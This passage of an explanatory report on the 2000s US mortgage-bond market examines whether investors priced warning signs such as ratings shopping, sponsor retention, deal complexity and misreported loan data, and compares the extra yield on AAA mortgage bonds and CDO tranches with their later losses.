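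Buyers' suspicion made ratings shopping less profitable, but the arranger still had a reason to hide the lower rating. On the $10 million BBB class, a split rating costs the arranger about 15 basis points, or $15,000 a year. Dropping the lower rating avoids this, but having only one rating adds 2 to 5 percent to the spread, or $3,000 to $7,500 a year. The arranger comes out ahead even before counting the benefit of a higher average rating. He and colleagues wondered why arrangers didn't shop for every deal, and suggested that a little-known issuer might gain more from showing all three ratings, even if they disagreed.

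The largest issuers seem to have shopped for ratings more than others did. In 2004–2006, agencies disagreed on 14 percent of the largest issuers' multi-rated tranches, compared with 21 percent for other issuers, and the largest issuers were also more likely to publish only one rating. Buyers couldn't tell from a single deal whether the agencies had agreed or the arranger had dropped one that disagreed.

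The number of ratings had a similar effect on AAA yields, but the evidence is statistically weaker. The test of split ratings doesn't apply to AAA bonds, because He and colleagues counted a tranche as AAA only if every agency that rated it gave it the top grade. AAA buyers therefore couldn't use disagreement between agencies as a warning sign.

### Whether the lender and sponsor had money at stake

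A lender has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay if it sells the loans to another firm than if it keeps them. Buyers could usually see from the prospectus whether a deal's loans came from the sponsor (the firm that assembled the pool) and its affiliates or from unrelated lenders. In *Works of Friction?*, Demiroglu and James (2009) studied 526 Alt-A deals from 2003 to 2007. The sponsor or its affiliates had made all the loans in 56 percent of the deals, and unrelated lenders had made all the loans in 20 percent.

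By August 2009, the average loss was 2.1 percent of the pool in the first group and 4.4 percent in the second, partly because the second group's loans were visibly riskier. After controlling for those visible risks and for changes in house prices, Demiroglu and James still found losses 0.76 percentage points higher when the lenders were unrelated to the sponsor. The pattern was stronger in pools with a larger share of poorly documented loans. It was also present by July 2006, before house prices began to fall, so it doesn't depend only on the crash.

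Yields moved in the same direction. A one-standard-deviation rise (41 percentage points) in the share of loans from the sponsor's own lenders went with a yield about 5 basis points lower. But this is the average yield on all the bonds in a deal, so it doesn't compare bonds with the same rating. Deals with unrelated lenders also had a smaller AAA share, which raises the average yield even if no individual bond pays more. In the $100 million deal, moving $4 million from the AAA class to the BBB class raises the average spread by about 5 basis points. The agencies had therefore taken some account of the problem, and the yield result is only weak evidence that buyers made further allowance for it.

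He and colleagues report that bonds paid more when the lender also serviced the loans, meaning it collected the payments and dealt with defaults. This is somewhat at odds with the previous result. In the Alt-A sample, nearly all the deals with related lenders had this arrangement. Demiroglu and James expected a lender that kept the servicing to choose its loans more carefully, because it would earn fees as long as borrowers kept paying. He and colleagues thought an outside servicer might act as a check, because it could refuse to take on loans it expected to fail.

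#### The size of the first-loss tranche

The sponsor often kept the lowest, or first-loss, tranche. Keeping a large one ties up money and costs more if the loans are bad, so it can credibly show the sponsor's confidence in a pool. Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, tested this on deals from 2001–2002 and 2005 containing about 500,000 loans. They predicted each pool's delinquency rate from credit scores, loan sizes and other visible features, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rate.

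Pools with an above-median first-loss tranche had a delinquency rate 1.8 percentage points lower than others, relative to the predictions, compared with an average rate of 28 percent. The difference was about 3.6 points in pools with many undocumented loans, where the sponsor was most likely to know something that buyers didn't. The amount of middle-ranking bonds had no similar relationship with delinquency, so subordination in general was not a substitute for a large first-loss tranche.

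Begley and Purnanandam found that, controlling for ratings, buyers accepted spreads about 25 basis points lower on bonds from deals with large first-loss tranches. The whole effect came from pools with many undocumented loans and was concentrated in bonds rated below AAA. If buyers had only wanted more protection from losses, they should have accepted lower spreads in well-documented pools too. Fitch said in 2008 that it made no specific adjustment for whether the parties to a deal had kept the first-loss piece, so buyers could add that information to the rating.

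The yield test has limits. It used only 379 observations, and it grouped ratings into four broad classes, so BBB+ and BBB− bonds counted as equal. Deals with large first-loss tranches might have had more bonds at the stronger end of each class. The sponsor could also sell the first-loss tranche later, although buyers of such risky bonds tended to be specialists who would be hard to fool.

#### The age of the loans

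A lender with good loans risks less by waiting to sell them, because fewer will default in the meantime. In *Are Lemons Sold First?*, Adelino, Gerardi and Hartman-Glaser (2018) found that loans sold at least five months after they were made were about 5 percentage points less likely to default than visibly similar loans sold immediately. The average default rate was 16 percent. The pattern remained when they kept only loans that had survived their first nine months, so it did not arise merely because loans that default early never reach a later sale. It was absent among loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed investors against default.

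AAA investors did respond to the average age of the loans. AAA spreads averaged 28 basis points, and they were 1.5 to 2 basis points lower for each extra month of average loan age. For Alt-A deals, they were 2.4 basis points lower per month. Spreads were lowest when the loans averaged four or five months old, but there were too few older pools to say much about spreads beyond that age.

On the $80 million AAA class, 2 basis points are worth $16,000 a year. Buyers may have taken the delay as a sign of confidence, or they may have preferred borrowers who had already made several payments. For defaults, the nine-month test helps separate these explanations, but Adelino and colleagues couldn't separate them for yields. Under either explanation, buyers used information about the pool that the AAA rating alone didn't give them.

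#### The sponsor's own credit rating

Buyers of AAA bonds also wanted more yield when the issuer's own credit rating had fallen, though He and colleagues found this only when they compared each issuer with itself over time. Lower-rated issuers tended to sell a larger part of each deal as AAA, which gave buyers one reason to worry. Another is that a weak sponsor can't rescue a struggling deal, whereas a healthy one may do so to protect its reputation, even though it has no legal duty to. An investor could have this second concern without thinking the bond's rating was too generous.

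### Complicated deals

An arranger can also make a bond harder to judge by making the deal more complicated. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, measured deal complexity for floating-rate subprime and Alt-A bonds issued from 1999 to 2007. Their index combined five counts for each deal: separate groups of loans, bonds, pages in the prospectus supplement, pages on the loans, and pages on how payments reached investors. The average supplement had 147 pages, and one had almost 400.

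When a deal was one standard deviation more complex, its AAA bonds were 6.2 percentage points more likely to have defaulted by August 2013, counting a fall to a very low rating as a default. This was an increase of about 17 percent over the average AAA default rate in the sample. The published version, *Complexity in Structured Finance* (2019), reports an increase of 18 percent and also lower returns on bonds from complex deals.

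Arrangers may need a more elaborate structure to turn weak loans into safe bonds, but if the structure works, the bonds shouldn't default more often. Ghent and colleagues found that complexity had almost the same effect on AAA bonds after they controlled for the share of loans that went into foreclosure (6.1 points instead of 6.2). This suggests that complexity wasn't only a symptom of bad loans and that the rules for dividing the money were part of the problem. Many deals released surplus interest to junior investors if the loans passed certain tests. A servicer that owned the lowest tranche could change the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date. The deal would then pass its tests and pay out money that might later have protected the AAA holders.

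Investors received no extra yield for this risk. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with a spread about 1 basis point lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result was similar for AAA bonds alone.

He and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the number of tranches raised AAA spreads by a little more than 10 percent. On a floating-rate AAA bond with a spread of 26 basis points, the average in the study by Ghent and colleagues, a 10 percent increase is less than 3 basis points, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. He and colleagues also included fixed-rate bonds, for which arrangers often create extra tranches to divide the early-repayment risk among investors. Some of those tranches have high yields for reasons unrelated to credit. Ghent and colleagues left out fixed-rate bonds for this reason, so their result is the better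 guide to whether investors charged for the credit risk in complex deals.

### What buyers could not see

Some of the information that buyers received was false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that sellers had misstated the borrower's equity in the home for 7 to 14 percent of loans, for example by not disclosing a second mortgage. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. The problem affected bonds from every reputable firm in the study, so buyers couldn't avoid it by choosing a well-known firm.

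*Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) used a broader definition that covered undisclosed second mortgages, inflated appraisals and borrowers whom the seller had wrongly described as living in the house. About 48 percent of loans had at least one of these problems, and those loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. In two-thirds of the cases with an undisclosed second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans, so it should have known about the second.

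*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a survey of research on fraud in the mortgage market, cites two studies that tested whether signs of misreporting affected the prices of mortgage bonds and found no effect. Underwriters knew more than investors did because they paid outside firms to check samples of loans. They put many of the rejected loans into deals anyway, without giving investors the results. Griffin discloses a financial interest in the subject, as the owner of one firm that consults on mortgage fraud and another that is a party to lawsuits against banks.

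Yields didn't respond, perhaps because buyers didn't know about the false data, or perhaps because they knew that some of it was unreliable and didn't care. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a reply to an early version of the paper by Piskorski and colleagues, argued that deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. An investor who was sure that house prices would keep rising could have reasoned that a borrower in trouble could sell the house and repay both mortgages. The higher default rates show that such an investor would have been wrong, but we can't determine from the yields alone which explanation is right.

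Even a buyer who expected some fraud would have had trouble pricing it bond by bond. Suppose buyers assume that a tenth of all loans have false data and charge an extra 2 basis points on every bond. If one pool has no false data and another has 20 percent, both pay the same premium. A test that compares the two pools will find no price effect, even though buyers have charged for the average amount of fraud. The results therefore show that buyers couldn't tell which pools were worst, but they don't show that buyers believed every number in the prospectus.

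Buyers also could see little of what happened inside the agencies. Griffin reports that ratings of both mortgage bonds and CDOs became more optimistic between 2003 and 2007. In CDOs, agencies often allowed larger AAA classes than their own models supported, and Griffin cites an estimate that AAA bonds would have been BBB without these adjustments. The models also produced generous ratings, because they assumed an average correlation of about 0.01 between defaults on the mortgage bonds in a CDO. In the first section's example of two $1 bonds, a correlation of 0.01 gives the senior claim a 1.1 percent chance of failing, compared with 2.8 percent at a correlation of 0.20.

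### Does the cost of seeing a sign explain its price?

If investors were rational but busy, they should have charged for signs that were easy to see, less reliably for signs that took work to find, and nothing for hidden ones. The table sorts the signs by how easy they were to see. This sorting is a judgement, and the effect sizes are not directly comparable because the studies used different samples and measures.

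| Sign | Cost to the buyer of seeing it | Did bonds or loans with the sign do worse? | Extra yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large issuer during the boom | Low | Yes | About 13% of the spread for AAA, 10% below AAA |
| Fewer than three ratings | Low | Yes, for single-rated bonds below AAA | 4–9% of the spread below AAA, less certain for AAA |
| Agencies disagree | Low | Not tested here | About 10% of the spread below AAA |
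| Lender unrelated to sponsor | Low | Yes | About 5 basis points on the deal average, partly from a smaller AAA share |
| Recently made loans | Low | Yes | 1.5–2 basis points for each month younger, for AAA |
| Fall in issuer's own rating | Low | Not tested here | Some for AAA, in one version of the test |
| More adjustable-rate loans | Low | Yes | None found |
| Small first-loss tranche | Moderate | Yes | About 25 basis points, mostly below AAA |
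| Complicated structure | High | Yes | None found |
| False loan data | Hidden | Yes | None found |

The pattern broadly fits, since buyers charged for most of the signs that were easy to see and for neither of the two that were hardest to see. The first-loss tranche falls in between, because its size was in the deal's documents but a buyer had to compare it with other deals to know whether it was unusually small. Only buyers of tranches rated below AAA, who had the most to lose from a bad pool, seem to have made that comparison.

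Adjustable-rate loans are an exception. The prospectus disclosed their share of the pool, and Demiroglu and James found that losses were 2.8 percentage points higher in deals made up entirely of such loans than in deals with none, but they found no corresponding difference in yields. This may be partly because they used the yield itself rather than the spread over a benchmark. Bonds backed by adjustable-rate loans often start with lower yields than fixed-rate bonds, which could hide some extra yield for credit risk.

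Complexity is also harder to classify than the table suggests. Buyers could easily count the pages of a prospectus or the tranches in a deal, and they didn't need to understand a 400-page document to ask for another 5 basis points because of its length. But they lacked evidence that long documents went with more defaults, since most of the defaults hadn't happened yet. The danger of relying on an agency's best customer, by contrast, was easy to understand in advance. So the table probably overstates the importance of the effort needed to spot a sign and understates the importance of having a clear reason to worry about it.

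The ten signs are also not independent tests, because large issuers sold deals with more tranches, were more likely to publish a single rating and had more loans in the states where house prices later fell most. He and colleagues included several of these features in the same regression, but no study here tested all ten signs together. Some of the premiums in the table may therefore be the same few basis points measured in different ways.

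The best evidence comes from signs that were more useful to buyers in some pools than in others. The size of the first-loss tranche affected yields only where many loans lacked documents, and loan age had its largest effect in Alt-A deals, where documents were also often missing. In both cases, buyers responded most to what the seller did when they had the least information about the borrowers. Neither illiquidity nor a general dislike of mortgage bonds easily explains this pattern.

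However, Griffin and Maturana found that misreporting was about as common among fully documented loans as among poorly documented ones. A buyer who accepted a lower yield on a well-documented pool would therefore have been about as exposed to misreporting.

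## Judging whether the extra yield covered the losses

Buyers demanded a few extra basis points of yield for most of the warning signs that were easy to see. Whether that was enough depends on how much AAA bonds later lost and how likely those losses looked beforehand. AAA mortgage bonds lost less than their reputation suggests, and a small premium could have covered the expected losses. By contrast, the AAA tranches of ABS CDOs lost more than half their value, and their spreads were far too small for a risk of that size.

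### What AAA mortgage bonds lost

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, assembled payment records for 143,232 US mortgage bonds from 8,615 deals. Nearly all of them lacked a government-linked guarantee. For bonds issued by 2008, they added up the principal that investors had lost by December 2013, weighting each bond by its size. AAA bonds had lost 2.3 percent on average (2.2 percent in the paper's detailed tables), AA bonds 33 percent and BBB bonds 47 percent. The AAA losses varied widely by type of loan and year of issue:

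| AAA bonds backed by | All years to 2008 | Issued before 2003 | Issued 2003–2005 | Issued 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All home loans | 2.2% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Prime loans | 1.3% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Alt-A loans | 6.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Subprime loans | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

AAA bonds backed by the worst loans lost the least because they had more subordination beneath them. Total losses were similar, at 10.0 percent on subprime deals and 10.9 percent on Alt-A deals, counting bonds of every rating. But *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) puts the average subordination beneath AAA bonds at 23 percent in subprime deals and only 6 percent in prime and Alt-A deals. With that much subordination, a 10 percent loss on a subprime deal would not reach the AAA bonds, while an 11 percent loss on an Alt-A deal would. The agencies'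 most expensive mistake was requiring too little subordination for loans that had looked fairly safe.

A 2.3 percent loss is still very large for a AAA bond. Moody's benchmark for the expected loss over ten years is 0.0055 percent for a AAA bond, about 400 times less, and 3.35 percent for a BBB− bond. Ospina and Uhlig write that AAA bonds "did ok", by which they mean compared with the usual story of the crisis, and they accept that the rating gave no reason to expect such losses. The loss figure stops in 2013, when the AAA bonds still had $341 billion of lower-rated bonds beneath them, so Ospina and Uhlig expected the final losses to be only somewhat higher.

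They also calculated that someone who bought all the AAA bonds at face value and held them would have earned between 2.4 and 3.3 percent a year, depending on whether the principal still outstanding in 2013 was worth 80 or 100 percent of its face value. This was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than three-month Treasury bills paid.

These returns are a poor guide to whether the extra yield covered the losses, because they depend so much on interest rates. Subprime AAA bonds returned between 1.6 and 2.6 percent a year and prime ones between 3.6 and 4.3 percent, even though the subprime bonds lost less principal. Almost 90 percent of the subprime bonds paid a floating rate, compared with about 46 percent of the prime bonds. Short-term rates fell sharply during the crisis, which reduced the interest paid on floating-rate bonds, even those from sound companies.

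Below AAA, yields were far too low to cover the losses, regardless of such details. AA bonds returned between −7.9 and −6.2 percent a year, and BBB bonds did worse. Yields at these grades did, however, help to predict which bonds would do badly.

### How 37 percent of AAA bonds could default and lose so little

In the sample that Ghent and colleagues used to study complicated deals, 37 percent of AAA tranches had defaulted by August 2013. This is compatible with an average loss of 2.3 percent because the two figures measure different things.

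Ghent and colleagues counted a bond as defaulted if it had lost any principal or if an agency had cut its rating to CCC+ or the equivalent. A bond that had lost one dollar, or nothing yet, counted the same as one that had lost everything. Ospina and Uhlig found that 28 percent of AAA bonds had suffered some loss, which is fairly close to 37 percent. If those bonds were of typical size, they lost about 8 percent on average.

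The share of bonds that default can also differ from the share of principal lost. Suppose the $80 million AAA class in the earlier example consists of three bonds of $25 million and two of $2.5 million, and the small ones take losses first. If each small bond loses a fifth of its principal, 40 percent of the AAA bonds have defaulted, but AAA investors as a group have lost only $1 million, or 1.25 percent of their principal.

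The samples differ too. Ospina and Uhlig included prime loans, fixed-rate bonds and deals from before 1999, which Ghent and colleagues left out. The average loss is the right number to compare with the extra yield for an investor with a broad portfolio, but someone who owned only a few AAA tranches had a much wider range of possible results.

### The AAA tranches of ABS CDOs

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 ABS CDOs, with a face value of $641 billion, issued between 1999 and 2007. They estimated that investors would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent. Senior AAA tranches lost 55 percent on average. Junior AAA tranches lost 80 percent, and more than half of them lost everything. Tranches at every grade below AAA lost more than 90 percent on average.

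The GSAMP deal from the first section shows how a AAA bond could lose so much. Its plain BBB tranche absorbed losses between 3.90 and 5.15 percent of the deal. Suppose a hypothetical CDO owns 100 such tranches from similar deals, and its AAA bonds have 25 percent subordination, the average for junior AAA tranches of CDOs built mainly from BBB bonds. If every mortgage pool loses 4.2 percent, each BBB tranche loses 24 percent of its principal and the CDO's AAA holders lose nothing. If every pool loses 5.15 percent, less than one percentage point more, the AAA holders lose everything.

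Buying tranches from 100 different deals did little to protect investors, because the deals shared many of the same risks. Each mortgage pool already contained loans from many parts of the country, so the BBB tranches were all exposed to much the same thing, a national fall in house prices. The CDOs also owned many of the same bonds. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime bonds appeared 36,901 times in the 727 deals, either directly or through credit default swaps that copied their performance. This turned $64 billion of BBB bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets.

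This copying helps explain how ABS CDOs could lose $420 billion when all the mortgage bonds in Ospina and Uhlig's data lost only $314 billion. CDOs also held other kinds of assets, including tranches of other CDOs. When a CDO lost money on a credit default swap, the buyer of the protection gained the same amount.

Arrangers also put unusually bad bonds into CDOs. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with bonds that no CDO in the data held. The bonds inside CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of other bonds with the same initial rating. They had also paid higher spreads at issue, so their pricing gave some warning. But their downgrades were still at least 50 percent more severe after the paper controlled for yield and other visible features, so a buyer who studied all of these would have seen only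 part of the problem.

Investors demanded a higher spread on AAA CDO tranches than on ordinary AAA mortgage tranches. Floating-rate AAA tranches paid an average spread of 44 basis points in the CDO sample, compared with 26 in the sample of subprime and Alt-A deals. Among the CDO tranches, those with higher spreads went on to lose more, even after Cordell and colleagues controlled for subordination and for the types of asset in the deal. So investors had some idea which CDO tranches were riskier, but the extra spread of about 18 basis points on CDO tranches was far too small, since the difference in risk turned out to be worth hundreds of basis points.

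### Cash losses and falling prices

Investors who sold between 2007 and 2009 could lose much more than 2.3 percent on an ordinary AAA mortgage bond. The usual measure of prices in this period is the ABX, the index of the cost of insuring subprime mortgage bonds, whose AAA version had dropped in June 2007. Each of its four series covered 20 deals and had a separate index for each rating.

Most of those prices were much too low if they are read as forecasts of cash losses. AAA subprime bonds issued from 2006 to 2008 had lost only 0.7 percent by 2013. Ospina and Uhlig cite a 2011 study by Stanton and Wallace, *The Bear's Lair*, which found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could justify the prices of the AAA index during the crisis. Changes in the index were only weakly related to the performance of the underlying loans.

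This doesn't prove that the prices were irrational. Investors in early 2009 had reason to fear a depression that never came, so the prices may have included a very large risk premium. The ABX also covered only 80 deals, which may have been worse than average.

Forced selling is another explanation. Suppose an insurer paid $100 for a bond that is now worth $60, and a downgrade has raised the capital it must hold against the bond from $1 to $20. Under fair-value accounting, the insurer has already recorded the $40 loss. Selling at $55 costs it another $5 but frees $20 of capital, so an insurer short of capital may accept the low price. If its accounts still show the bond at $100, selling means recording a $45 loss at once, so it does better to wait.

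*Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales* (Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 5,014 repeat trades of mortgage bonds by US insurers from 2006 to 2009. Property insurers had to use fair-value accounting for these bonds throughout, but life insurers did not until 2009. The study used negative operating cash flow to identify insurers under strain for reasons unrelated to mortgages, since that measure mostly reflects the insurance business. Among property insurers with negative cash flow, a one-standard-deviation worsening in cash flow was associated with sale prices 8 to 12 percent lower. The discounts were largest on the bonds whose credit quality had fallen most.

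The result compares strained sellers with other sellers, so it leaves out any discount that all sellers had to accept. It also covers only insurers. Merrill and colleagues cite work by Boyson, Helwege and Jindra arguing that banks, on the whole, did not hold fire sales because they had other ways to relieve pressure on their capital. There is good evidence that some bonds sold for less than they were worth, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in the ABX came from forced selling.

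For ABS CDOs, it is harder to separate cash losses from low prices. By March 2011, 213 of the 727 deals had paid down or liquidated, and the proceeds of a liquidation depend on what buyers will pay at the time. About 29 percent of the estimated $420 billion in losses had not yet occurred, and Cordell and colleagues relied partly on ABX prices to predict them. A depressed market may therefore explain some of the 55 and 80 percent losses, but probably not most of them. BBB subprime bonds issued from 2006 to 2008 had lost about 87 percent of their principal by 2013, so a CDO made of those bonds would have failed even if it had never sold one.

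### A break-even sum

Suppose a AAA mortgage bond pays 15 basis points a year more than a AAA company bond. This is an assumption, but it is in line with the small premiums in the earlier sections. The average life of the US tranches studied by He and colleagues was 5.6 years, so the investor collects:

0.15% × 5.6 = 0.84% of principal

If a housing crash has probability p and costs the investor a share L of the principal, the extra yield covers the expected loss as long as:

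p < 0.84% / L

The break-even probability is about 37 percent for a loss of 2.3 percent and about 1.7 percent for a loss of 50 percent. The table applies this calculation to investors' actual losses. Its last column adds a risk premium, using the multiple of 2.5 from the recession bond in the third section.

| AAA bond | Loss in the crash | Break-even probability | Break-even if crash insurance costs 2.5 times the expected payout |
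|---|---|---|---|
| Average mortgage bond | 2.3% | 37% | 15% |
| Mortgage bond issued 2006–2008 | 4.8% | 18% | 7% |
| Alt-A bond issued 2006–2008 | 9.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Subprime bond issued 2006–2008 | 0.7% | Covered even if a crash is certain | About 50% |
| Senior tranche of an ABS CDO | 55% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Junior tranche of an ABS CDO | 80% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The risk premium is the most important omission from the simple calculation, and a multiple of 2.5 may be too low. At the multiple of ten used earlier for a depression, the break-even probability for the average mortgage bond falls below 4 percent.

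The calculation also assumes that the whole 15 basis points compensates for credit risk. The earlier estimate of trading costs suggested that an investor who planned to sell after five years would want about 9 basis points for illiquidity. That leaves 6 for credit risk, or 0.34 percent over 5.6 years, and lowers the break-even probability for the average mortgage bond from 37 to 15 percent. If crash insurance is also priced at 2.5 times its expected payout, the probability drops to 6 percent. The calculation favors the bonds in smaller ways too, by assuming that the investor keeps collecting extra yield on principal that is gone and never has to sell at a crisis price.

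CDO tranches paid more than ordinary mortgage tranches, so 15 basis points may be too low for them. But even if the entire average spread of 44 basis points compensated for default risk, it would come to only 2.5 percent of principal over 5.6 years. That covers a 55 percent loss only if the probability of a crash is below 4.5 percent, and allowing for a risk premium would lower that threshold.

### Did investors trust the ratings or share the agencies' mistake?

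Whether a premium was reasonable therefore depends on how likely a crash seemed. Investors could have accepted a small premium because they left the analysis to the agencies, or because they did their own and reached the same mistaken view of house prices. In the second case, we can infer little about their trust in ratings from a small premium.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

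df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first term is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices change over time. Investors could have misjudged either one.

To test the first, Gerardi and colleagues estimated models on data available at the end of 2004, then put in the house prices that came later. The models predicted a large rise in foreclosures from 2007. They did better with records of homeowners in Massachusetts, where prices had fallen more than 20 percent around 1990, than with the industry's usual loan records. Loan records count someone who refinances twice and then defaults as two successes and one failure, while ownership records count only the failure. House prices were rising when most subprime loans were made, so struggling borrowers could usually refinance, and the loan records made them look safer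 than they were.

Bank analysts also understood that losses depended on house prices. In August 2005, one bank estimated that a typical subprime deal would lose about 17 percent of its loans' value in a "meltdown", which it considered 5 percent likely. It gave a 50 percent chance to house prices rising 5 percent. Gerardi and colleagues describe the meltdown as a 5 percent fall in house prices over the life of the deal, but *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* quotes an account in which prices fall by 5 percent a year in the near term. In that account, deals lose 11.1 percent even if prices stay flat. The paper attributes such forecasts to Lehman Brothers.

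By early 2009, the ABX implied a loss of 18.3 percent on the same kind of deal, which makes the forecast look very accurate, though less so if the ABX overstated losses at the time. Either way, the analysts had clearly seen that falling house prices would be disastrous for subprime loans, but had judged a fall unlikely.

This fits well with the low yields on ordinary AAA subprime bonds. Their subordination averaged 23 percent, so their holders would have lost nothing even in the meltdown. An investor who read the bank's report could have accepted a spread of 20 basis points without ever looking at a rating.

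With CDOs, by contrast, an investor could have accepted the bank's optimistic probabilities and still have had good reason to refuse the bond. According to Cordell and colleagues, losses of 8 percent were enough to wipe out the BBB bonds in an average subprime deal. Surplus interest might have absorbed some of the 17 percent loss in the meltdown, perhaps 6 points over three years at the rate in the GSAMP deal, leaving 11. A CDO made of BBB bonds would therefore have been almost worthless in the meltdown. A 5 percent chance of losing nearly everything is an expected loss of almost 5 percent, twice what the average AAA CDO spread would have paid over 5.6 years.

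Shared optimism about house prices therefore can't fully explain what buyers paid for these CDOs. Some buyers must also have relied on the rating, or failed to work out how a bad year for mortgages would affect a pool of BBB tranches. The calculation uses averages and applies less well to CDOs built mainly from bonds rated A or higher, which made up just over half of the market by value.

#### What insiders did with their own money

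A bank's published forecast is weak evidence of what its staff believed, since the bank was also selling the bonds. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) avoided this problem in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by studying the homes that mid-level managers in securitization bought and sold for themselves. On average, these managers neither sold before the crash nor became more cautious about buying. Ghent and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people in the subprime business did not expect a large fall in house prices.

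People also buy homes to live in, and a manager with a large bonus might buy a bigger house despite some doubts about the market. The managers were also on the selling side, so their purchases aren't direct evidence of what a pension fund or a foreign bank believed. But the study is evidence against the idea that the sellers knew a crash was coming and hid it.

The banks' own losses also suggest that they believed the tranches were safe. Cordell and colleagues compared the largest CDO dealers, controlling for the features of their deals. The four with the worst results, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, also lost heavily on CDOs themselves. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion and UBS $21.8 billion. The FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, concluded that the big arrangers and bond insurers had believed their own models and kept the tranches they thought safest. The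 losses are only partial evidence of this belief, because a bank can also end up with tranches that nobody else will buy, and a trader paid on annual results may not care what happens to the bank later.

Falling house prices explain a lot of the losses, but the agencies' mistakes were not only about prices. Ospina and Uhlig compared bonds by the states where their loans were located and found that each extra percentage point of price decline between 2006 and 2009 was associated with about half a point more in losses. Later bonds did worse even after Ospina and Uhlig controlled for prices, which they cautiously took as a sign that rating standards had slipped. Gerardi and colleagues also found that their models often predicted too few defaults. They could not tell whether lending had become worse in ways that the data didn't record or the models understated the damage from a large fall in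 prices.

#### Neglected risk

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny offered a theory of the shared mistake in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In their model, investors don't consider some unlikely outcomes at all, and banks meet the demand for safe assets with bonds that are safe only if those outcomes don't happen.

Suppose the pool in the earlier $100 million deal loses $5 million in normal times, $15 million in a slump and $25 million in a crash. Buyers who think only about the first two will treat the $80 million of AAA bonds as riskless. Once they realize that a crash is possible, they have to price in a $5 million loss on those bonds. Even if the probability of a crash is 10 percent, the expected loss is only 0.6 percent of the AAA class. But the buyers wanted something completely safe, and if they all try to sell at once, the price can fall much further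 than that. The theory can therefore explain both the small premium before the crisis and the collapse in prices during it.

The bank's report is evidence against the theory that investors neglected the risk. In it, the bank identified the crash, estimated the damage and gave it a probability, so it underestimated the risk rather than neglecting it. AAA spreads also varied with the age of the loans and the size of the issuer, which would make little sense if buyers thought the bonds were riskless. The theory is hard to test, since almost any unpleasant surprise can be called a neglected risk after the fact. It fits CDOs better, because investors could have known a crash was possible without ever considering that it would destroy all the BBB bonds at once.

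It also does not explain why people came to believe that house prices were safe. Foote, Gerardi and Willen ask why homebuyers and mortgage investors made the same bad decisions, and argue that economists should admit how little they understand about bubbles.

Economists publicly debated in 2005 whether houses were overpriced, and the hedge fund manager John Paulson made billions by betting against subprime bonds. But until the middle of 2005, investors who expected losses could do little except refuse to buy. The standard contract for credit default swaps on mortgage bonds dates from July 2005, and the ABX index from January 2006. Before then, the yields on new mortgage bonds mainly reflected the opinions of people who were willing to own them. Afterwards, pessimists could buy protection, but arrangers put the other side of those trades into new CDOs. Of the $201 billion of credit default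 swaps that Cordell and colleagues found inside ABS CDOs, 93 percent were in deals issued after the first half of 2005.

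## Asking who bought the bonds and whether they had reason to care

Some buyers of mortgage bonds could doubt a rating and still want the bond, because the rating reduced the capital their regulator required, satisfied their fund's rules or helped them reach a profit target. Such a buyer might accept the same low yield as one who trusted the rating.

Studies of investors' holdings suggest that different buyers had different reasons for buying the bonds. Financially weak life insurers seem to have used highly rated bonds to take extra risk, while mutual fund managers bought according to their beliefs. The Swiss bank UBS mostly trusted the AAA ratings on CDO tranches, including tranches it had created.

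### How a rating lowers a bank's capital

Regulators make banks fund part of each asset with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under risk-based capital rules, the amount depends on the type of asset and often on its rating. For bonds, US banks calculated it like this:

capital = value of the bond × risk weight × 8 percent

Before 2002, a commercial mortgage bond (CMBS) with any investment-grade rating had a risk weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed 8 cents of capital for each dollar of bonds. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), a Federal Register notice from four US regulators, tied the weight to the rating, effective January 1, 2002. The weight on AAA and AA bonds fell to 20 percent, which cut the required capital to 1.6 cents. The table shows the capital charges that Stanton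 and Wallace report for banks and life insurers, in cents per dollar of CMBS.

| Rating | Banks, 1997–2001 | Banks, from 2002 | Life insurers, 1997–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| A | 8 | 4 | 0.3 |
| BBB | 8 | 8 | 1 |

If the $80 million AAA class in the earlier example had been CMBS, a bank buying all of it would have needed $6.4 million of capital before the change and $1.28 million afterwards.

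This saving can hide doubt in the yield. Suppose a bank decides what spread it needs as follows:

required spread = b + d + k × c

Here b is the spread the bank would want if it trusted the rating and faced no capital rule, and d is the extra spread it wants because it doubts the rating. k is the capital required per dollar, and c is how much more a dollar of capital costs each year than a dollar of borrowing. If c is 5 percentage points, the rule change cuts the last term from 40 basis points to 8, so the bank will accept a spread 32 basis points lower.

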